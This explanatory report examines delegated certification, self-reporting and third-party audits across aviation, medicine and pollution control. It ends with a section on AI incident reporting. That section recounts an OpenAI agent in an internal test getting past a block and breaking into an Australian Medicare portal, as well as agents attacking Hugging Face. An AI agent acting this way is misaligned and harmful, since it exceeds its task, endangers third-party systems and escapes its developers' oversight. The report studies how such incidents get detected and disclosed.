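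The Special Committee was far more favourable. It called the certification system effective, defended delegation and recommended improvements to both. It also asked experts whether treating the MAX as a new type would have made it safer. All of them said no, because the FAA had already examined the parts that changed.

That answer would be more convincing if the FAA had properly examined MCAS. The experts may be right that recertifying unchanged parts would have wasted time, but this has little bearing on whether the FAA should have delegated its judgement of the new software. The Special Committee also described its approach, which included interviewing people at the FAA, Boeing and elsewhere in the industry, as collaborative rather than investigatory. Its opinion on how certification generally works therefore deserves more weight than its opinion on what went wrong with the MAX.

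The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The agency had too few specialists on the project, and some of its engineers had little experience in important technical areas.

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. It also found that the ODA's structure did not make Boeing's delegates independent enough.

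The evidence seems to show that every certification system relies heavily on the manufacturer's engineers, including the systems that produced very safe aircraft. The particular weakness in the MAX programme was probably that Boeing supplied both the safety judgement and the information the FAA used to decide whether to check it. More FAA staff would probably have helped only if they had learned how MCAS had changed.

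### Pressure on delegated engineers

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, after the FAA found evidence that managers were pressuring them. Almost 40% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 25% said it had come from outside their direct chain of command. These responses are employees' own perceptions and don't show how many findings changed as a result. They are still alarming, because a delegate's job is to tell Boeing when a design does not comply.

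The problem extended beyond Boeing. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate committee's staff that he had to both prepare engines for tests and conduct the tests on the FAA's behalf. Auditors who are paid by the companies they audit face a similar conflict.

Delegates could report such pressure to the FAA, but this too had become harder. According to Dostert, they could speak directly to FAA engineers under the older system, but Boeing later required them to get permission first. In 2022 the FAA adopted a policy that lets delegates contact its officials at any time and requires companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result. This is an improvement, but it leaves the company to investigate itself.

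An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect delegates' pay and chances of being laid off.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a 2018 law. But in December 2020 it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which repealed parts of that law and addressed many of the failures in the MAX programme.

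| Failure in the MAX programme | What the 2020 law requires |
|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not know how MCAS had changed | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail |
| Nobody adequately tested the assumptions about pilots | The FAA must review such assumptions before it delegates work on a critical design feature |
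| Boeing selected its own delegates | The FAA must approve each delegate and assign advisers to them |
| Managers put pressure on delegates | Interfering with a delegate's work is illegal |
| The FAA assessed changes separately | The FAA must revise its rules so that a modified design gets a safety analysis of the whole aircraft |

The disclosure rule is probably the most important, because the other protections depend on the FAA knowing what to examine. It still relies on the manufacturer to recognise critical information and hand it over. A company that broke the rule would now face penalties, but the FAA might not discover the breach until an accident.

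The FAA has been slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. The law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks across a company, but the FAA did not issue the final rule until 2024. Two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in February 2021 were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on modified designs.

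### Europe's separate review

The FAA and EASA normally accept most of each other's certification work, so EASA had approved the original MAX without examining everything itself. After the second crash, EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did and insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself rather than relying on the FAA's work. It also widened its review from MCAS to the rest of the flight controls and to how pilots would cope with failures, and had its own pilots fly the modified aircraft.

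The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Both required essentially the same changes to MCAS, which now compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. Unlike the FAA, EASA let pilots disable the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, if it went off by mistake, and temporarily banned some high-precision landings. EASA also pressed Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data for later versions.

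EASA's review was useful even though the main fix was the same, because the agency was free to reach a different conclusion. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence than its original acceptance of the FAA's work.

In December 2020, investigators for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, even a test that the regulator ran was not fully independent of the company, which was another reason to want a second opinion on the repaired aircraft.

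### The door plug and the missing record

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody was killed. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was closed. Nobody recorded the removal, so inspectors did not know to check the plug.

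The design was not at fault this time. An aircraft is safe only if the factory builds it to the approved design, and much of the evidence that it did so is the manufacturer's own records. A reviewer reading the Alaska aircraft's file would have found no sign of a problem. The board mainly blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated lapses in recording the removal of parts.

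In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It certified this one itself, but that did not prevent the accident. Missing bolts behind a cabin wall are hard to find in a final inspection. To catch the mistake, an inspector would have had to watch the work or notice that the repair required opening the plug.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) later found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems at Boeing and made 16 recommendations. It also found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure, this time in manufacturing.

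### Delegation to Boeing since 2025

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025.

In September 2025 the FAA also returned part of Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA then began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to observe production.

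That is a sensible trade if the inspectors spend the time on the factory floor, where they might have seen workers open the door plug. The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its inspectors with Boeing's delegates. If the inspectors find more faults on similar aircraft, the delegates are probably missing some or letting them through.

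## When is a self-report the best evidence available?

FAA inspectors can compare a finished aircraft with its approved design, but they are seldom in the cockpit when a crew mishears an instruction and corrects the mistake in time. A near miss leaves no wreckage, and sometimes only the people involved know it happened. Similarly, a doctor may be the first to see a patient react badly to a new drug, and an AI developer may have the only full record of what its model did during an internal test.

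Outsiders would have to watch for a very long time to see a rare failure. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the NTSB, the accident board, on a crash near Washington, used radar data to count how often helicopters passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of airliners. There were 85 such passes in 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings at Reagan National Airport. Someone who watched 1,000 of those takeoffs and landings, chosen at random, would have had a 9% chance of seeing a close pass.

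People who make a mistake have a reason to keep quiet about it, so aviation authorities offer them leniency if they report it. This arrangement can fail if people don't trust the offer, or if the authority forgives the mistake and nobody fixes the cause.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

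The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. A year later NASA took over handling the reports, so that pilots would not have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System also accepts reports from controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who reports a violation within 10 days will not be fined or suspended, though the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly don't qualify.

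Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then destroy the original report and return the slip with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing. This protects the reporter, but nobody can check the story later. NASA cannot fix hazards itself, so it alerts those who can, such as an airport with confusing taxiway markings. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023.

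The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Pilots have the most reason to file when they think the FAA may find out anyway, so the reports probably over-represent violations that are easy to notice compared with hazards that involved no violation.

### Reports and flight data inside the airlines

Airlines and air traffic control have their own reporting programmes. At an airline, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff decides whether to accept each report and what to do about it.

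| Programme | Protection | What it excludes | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | No FAA fine or suspension | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, recent offenders | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
| Aviation Safety Action Program, for airline staff | No discipline based on an accepted report, and no public disclosure | Gross negligence, crime, substance abuse, falsification | 16,116 reports about Reagan National, February 2020 to October 2024 |
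| Air Traffic Safety Action Program, for controllers | No discipline based on an accepted report | Same as for airline staff | 520 reports about Reagan National, January 2011 to August 2023 |
| Flight data monitoring, from aircraft recorders | No FAA enforcement based on the data | Criminal or deliberate acts | Data from over 32 million flights in a shared FAA programme |

Flight data recorders capture what the aircraft did even if the crew noticed nothing unusual. The data can't show why the crew acted as they did, which an airline often needs to know to prevent a repeat.

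The FAA programme pools reports and flight data from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. A contractor removes identifying details before participants see the combined results. This confidentiality persuades airlines to contribute, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the data. Even the NTSB received only summaries of the staff reports when it investigated the Washington crash.

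### How Southwest Airlines used voluntary disclosure

An airline can also report its own violations through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. It avoids a penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA did not already know about it, and the airline develops a lasting fix.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes a failure of self-reporting at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline discovered that 46 of its Boeing 737s had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. The FAA had ordered the inspections because an Aloha Airlines 737 had lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988. Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. He should have made the airline ground the aircraft, but he encouraged it to file a formal disclosure, which he then accepted.

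Southwest claimed that it was now following the order, but the aircraft made 1,451 more flights in the eight days after the airline first told the inspector, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

The disclosure revealed a real problem, which the FAA might otherwise have missed for longer because it had last reviewed Southwest's system for following safety orders in 1999. But the inspector could accept and close a disclosure without a manager's review. The person who ran Southwest's disclosure programme had worked under the inspector at the FAA and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. Southwest had violated four safety orders a total of eight times since December 2006, and the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the cause.

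Two other FAA inspectors exposed what had happened. The FAA removed one of them from his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

The FAA proposed a record fine of $10.2 million. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008), Southwest called the missed inspections "routine and redundant" and "never a safety of flight issue". That is hard to accept given the five cracked fuselages. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

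The inspector general recommended that a second FAA official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the airline's solution before accepting another report of the same problem. The FAA agreed to both but refused to rotate its supervisors between airlines.

### Near misses before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB found that pilots and controllers had been reporting the danger for years.

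Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. (The radar count of very close passes is also 85, by coincidence.) In April 2024 a pilot told NASA about a collision warning on the approach along the river. A helicopter that the pilot never saw had passed about 300 feet below. The pilot asked for better separation between airliners and the helicopters that fly along the river.

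Controllers in the airport's tower had gone further. After a 2013 near miss in roughly the same place as the later collision, their working group proposed moving or removing that stretch of the helicopter route, but the FAA never adopted the idea. The group also asked for a warning about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

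Radar data could have shown how often aircraft came close to each other. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. Many of these encounters were probably safe, because the pilots could see each other and keep apart. The 85 closest passes average 2.2 a month, while pilots reported 1.5 a month. Another radar analysis found 5.6 a month within 500 feet. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it is hard to tell how many close passes the pilots failed to report.

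The FAA's software flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the agency's reviewers mostly looked for broken rules and did not classify any as a near midair collision. The other organisations knew even less. PSA did not have access to the radar data. The Army took no part in the shared data programme, and its own reporting system contained no reports of near misses from the area. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that helicopter operators did not know they had triggered collision warnings in airliners.

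The equipment that automatically instructs airliners to climb or descend suppresses those instructions below 900 feet during descent, so counting them could not reveal danger in the last part of the approach to Reagan National, where the collision happened. The rate looked reassuring because airliners near the airport got 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7.

Some people also withheld information out of fear. One FAA safety specialist spoke to investigators only after her retirement was final, and described several events that staff were required to report but hadn't. But controllers at the tower told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns. Giving someone both the combined data and the authority to move the route would probably have helped more than greater confidentiality.

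The FAA removed that section of the route six weeks after the crash. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. In July, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 of the board's recommendations be implemented.

### Reports of harm from medicines

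In the United States, a drug company must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can report to the company or the FDA but usually don't have to. They have less to fear from reporting than a pilot who has broken a rule, but reporting takes time, and a doctor often can't tell whether the drug caused the problem.

Most side effects therefore go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with a fuller count of side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects were missing from the reports, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious side effects were somewhat more likely to be reported than others in general practice, but not in hospitals. These studies are at least 20 years old, and reporting has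 since become easier, so the share may have changed.

That range makes it hard to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. Suppose the FDA has 60 reports of liver failure in people taking a drug. If 94% of cases go unreported, there were about 1,000 cases. At 82% there were about 330, and at 98% there were 3,000.

Even the true number of cases would not give a rate, because a rate also requires the number of people who took the drug. Some of those people would have had liver failure anyway. The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a news story or a lawsuit. Reports to NASA also fell by 39% in 2020, more because the pandemic cancelled flights than because the remaining flights were safer.

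### Testing a warning with Sentinel

Reports are useful for identifying harms that a drug might cause. To test whether the drug does cause them, the FDA can use Sentinel, a network of health insurers and other organisations that hold medical and billing records. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build such a system.

The partners keep their patients' records but store them in a common format. The FDA sends each partner the same computer program, which might find everyone who started taking a drug, count how many later went to hospital with bleeding, and do the same for people who started an older drug. The partners run the program and return the totals. The drug's manufacturer doesn't choose the patients, and a case counts even if no doctor suspected the drug, as long as it led to recorded treatment.

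An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, which could have meant it was more dangerous than warfarin, the standard treatment. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and may not have bothered to report it. In 2012 the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs, and found that bleeding did not seem more common on dabigatran.

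That comparison did little to adjust for differences between the patients. A larger 2014 FDA study of older Americans adjusted for them more thoroughly and found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the stomach and gut. Medical records can also miss harms that never reach a doctor. Sentinel therefore works best as a check on individual reports, since somebody usually has to notice a possible harm before the FDA knows what to count.

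### What AI developers must report

California's law requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

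In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and 15 days to report some other harms.

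These duties resemble the drug company's 15-day rule more than NASA's system, because companies can be penalized for failing to report and get little leniency when they do, though California exempts the reports from public-records requests. Both laws focus mainly on incidents that have already caused serious harm. Apart from the clause on deception, California's definition would exclude most of what pilots report to NASA, because nobody was hurt.

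### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public models. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way in after the site blocked its access to certain information.

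The dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
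| September 11 | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| September 14 | They began checking whether the weakness was real | 87 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had learned of it | 92 |

The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public website without a password. Services Australia did not know about this weakness for 83 days, so it could not fix it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But that assessment came three months late, and a breach of a more sensitive system could have done much more damage in that time.

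OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have sent a short warning and continued its investigation, though checking a report before sending it is reasonable and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepts in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

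A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt, and the report would have gone to California officials, not to the agency with the vulnerable server. A deadline also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past runs, which began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. To detect the breach earlier, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent more closely while it was running.

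The government lost time as well, partly because OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has also been slow to disclose its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of those cases, the agency reported the breach 50 days or more after learning of it.

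OpenAI's email had faults, but it was the best evidence available. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without it. Australia's government has since begun a forensic investigation, which can compare the company's account with the server's records, and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI has now warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day searching for others. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that it has searched its records as thoroughly as OpenAI.

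## When is a third-party test no better than the company's own?

Many outside testers see much less than the Medicare breach investigators can, or would rather not find a problem. In Gujarat, private auditors reported that factories met legal pollution limits when they did not. A German certifier visited a French maker of breast implants eight times without examining an implant. An American laboratory warned of a carcinogen in a popular heartburn drug, but its own test had created most of the carcinogen it measured.

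### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for the factories most likely to pollute, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

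Auditors in the scheme needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

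The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories, starting with the audits for 2009. They left 240 factories under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
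- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even an honest reading seldom matches its backcheck exactly, because pollution varies from day to day and the typical backcheck came ten days after the audit. But honest differences should go in both directions. Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked factories under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. For particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, and 73% as just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). In the backchecks, 59% of the factories were over the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

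Factories knew when the auditors were coming, so some may have run their filters harder that day, making an honest auditor's report look false. This can't be the whole explanation, because the backchecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. It seems that auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

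### The same auditors under both systems

The improvement could have come from more honest audit firms joining the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at one under the old. The researchers had divided the factories at random, so actual pollution in the two groups should have been similar at the start, and the factories under the new system later became cleaner.

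The firms' honesty therefore seems to have depended on the terms they worked under. The higher fee probably didn't help simply by paying for better staff or equipment, because a firm could have used those at all its factories. A firm may have sent its better teams to the factories under the new system, but that would have been a response to the new terms. The result was less conclusive when the researchers subtracted each backcheck from the matching audit reading. The same firms still looked more honest under the new system, but there were far fewer pairs to compare, so the difference could have been due to chance.

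The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because factories in the new system got all four together. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to test different combinations on different factories, and 473 factories were too few for that. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no backchecks can still invent the readings. Backchecks give an auditor less reason to be honest if factories can still hire whoever is lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the work.

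There is weak evidence about two of the changes. Reported pollution at factories in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy at the start of the year. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories in the old system after a backcheck there, presumably because they realised they could be caught.

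About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. For a common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group lowers the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

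The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced closure or a power cutoff more than 70% of the time. Those less than 50% over the limit faced these penalties less than 10% of the time, so more honest audits gave them little extra reason to change.

### PIP's breast implants

Under the EU rules of the time, a manufacturer had to get approval from a certifier, known as a notified body, before selling a high-risk medical device. It could choose among the certifiers that national governments had approved for the task, most of them private. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

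Around 2000, PIP began filling some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the company hid the fraud by keeping its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsifying invoices to show that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and discovered the fraud in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, which preliminary studies found were more likely to rupture.

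TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the file describing the implant's design, and inspect the company periodically to make sure it was following the approved system. It could also arrive unannounced, order tests and demand any information it needed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined, so it was checking only PIP's description of the implant, and PIP often made a different one.

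TÜV Rheinland maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The EU court partly agreed, ruling that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But it also ruled that a certifier must act if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, and that certification is partly meant to protect patients. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages.

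### Should the certifier have noticed?

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious. A German appeal court thought that regular, announced visits were enough because nothing pointed to fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women.

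The French court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the falsified invoices. If PIP had doctored its records well enough, reading them might have revealed nothing. The supplier's sales records would have been more reliable, and testing the implants would have been better still. If a quarter of the implants (an invented figure) contained industrial gel and a laboratory could tell the two gels apart, testing ten implants chosen at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one bad one.

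A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018 because, as Medical Xpress (2018) reports, it considered vigilance an obligation. In May 2021 an appeal court in Paris ruled in favour of another 2,700 women. According to Euronews (2021), one of TÜV Rheinland's lawyers had suggested that the certifier was a scapegoat, targeted because it was solvent, whereas PIP had gone bankrupt.

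According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, France's highest court quashed all or part of three appeal courts' judgments in May 2023 and sent the case to another appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the highest court held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise visits, or visits prompted by the facts, that might have exposed the defect.

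TÜV Rheinland was probably right that the rules didn't routinely require it to test implants, and PIP deceived it too. But for ten years it could have ordered a test and didn't, so its defence does little for a patient who took its approval as a sign that someone had checked the product.

### Valisure and ranitidine

Valisure, an American laboratory, didn't have Gujarat's problem, because it tested ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac, without a contract from the manufacturers. In September 2019 it petitioned the FDA to remove all ranitidine from the market. Lab Manager's *Ranitidine Zantac Recall Brings into Question Accuracy of Safety Testing Methods* reports that Valisure claimed to have found more than 3,000,000 nanograms per tablet of NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer. That amount would be more than 31,000 times the FDA's acceptable daily limit of 96 nanograms.

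Valisure had heated its samples to 130°C. This was a reasonable method to try because, as MedPage Today points out, the FDA had used the same protocol to find NDMA in blood pressure drugs. But heating ranitidine creates NDMA. A tablet with none would also have produced a very high reading, so the result provided almost no evidence about how much NDMA was in the tablet before the test (in Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio close to 1).

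The FDA tested ranitidine without heating it and found much lower levels of NDMA, as did foreign regulators using similar methods. Every sample in the FDA's published results still contained NDMA, and some were over the limit. In November 2019 the agency compared the amounts to what people get from grilled or smoked meat, RAPS reports. Several manufacturers recalled their products, and in December the FDA asked all manufacturers to test every batch before selling it. On April 1, 2020, it asked them to withdraw ranitidine because it had found that NDMA in some products increased over time and in warm storage.

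The FDA was right that Valisure's number bore no relation to what patients were swallowing. The heating test was crude, since it exposed the drug to temperatures it would never reach in a bathroom cabinet. But the drug did break down in the way Valisure had said, and the company was right about the underlying problem, which its chief executive, David Light, described to MedPage Today as "an unstable molecule".

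Valisure also suggested that ranitidine turned into NDMA inside the body. Later studies led by FDA scientists found no sign of this. RAPS reports that an earlier study of patients' urine, since retracted, had probably mistaken NDMA that formed after collection for NDMA from the body. Valisure had made much the same error, because its testing also produced NDMA in the sample.

A patient who ignored the warning because of the bad number would have kept taking a drug that the FDA wanted off the market about six months later. The danger was probably small. The FDA doesn't expect increased cancer risk even for someone who takes in the daily limit of NDMA every day for 70 years, and many samples were near or below that limit. But other heartburn drugs in which the FDA found no NDMA were easy to get, so there was little reason to accept even a small risk.

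### Remedies for five kinds of failure

The three cases involve five faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. Valisure, for example, would have made the same mistake even if a central fund had paid it.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays the tester | Gujarat, PIP | A fixed fee from a central fund | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
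| The company chooses the tester | Gujarat, PIP | Random assignment | Worked in Gujarat as part of the same package |
| The tester doesn't have to examine the product | PIP | Compulsory product tests and surprise visits | Indirect, from the backchecks in Gujarat |
| The tester sees only the records the company provides | PIP | Records from suppliers or customers | Mostly reasoning after the event |
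| The method gives the wrong answer | Ranitidine | A repeat test with a different method | Corrected Valisure's figure within weeks |

### Changing who pays and who chooses

If only the payment changes, the tester still hopes the company will choose it again, and if only the selection changes, the company can still offer the assigned tester a generous fee for a favorable report. Other evidence suggests that money and supervision work best together. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

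Honest audits cost more. The fee in the experiment was nearly twice what factories had been paying. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the total cost was about $1,300 per factory, including some of the pollution-control equipment that factories installed, and that cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

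A critic on the blog gulzar05 (2015) argued that nobody needed a long, expensive experiment to learn that auditors do better when the firms they audit don't choose and pay them. The critic added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works, such as school buildings. Although the direction of the result was predictable, its size was not. The old system was also a realistic comparison, since Gujarat had used it for more than a decade and many other industries still let companies hire their auditors.

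The experiment also helped to change policy. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. The new rules also require backchecks of the auditors' work. They set the auditors' fee in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. A permanent scheme may work less well than a two-year trial. Duflo and colleagues warn, for instance, that backcheckers could start colluding with the auditors.

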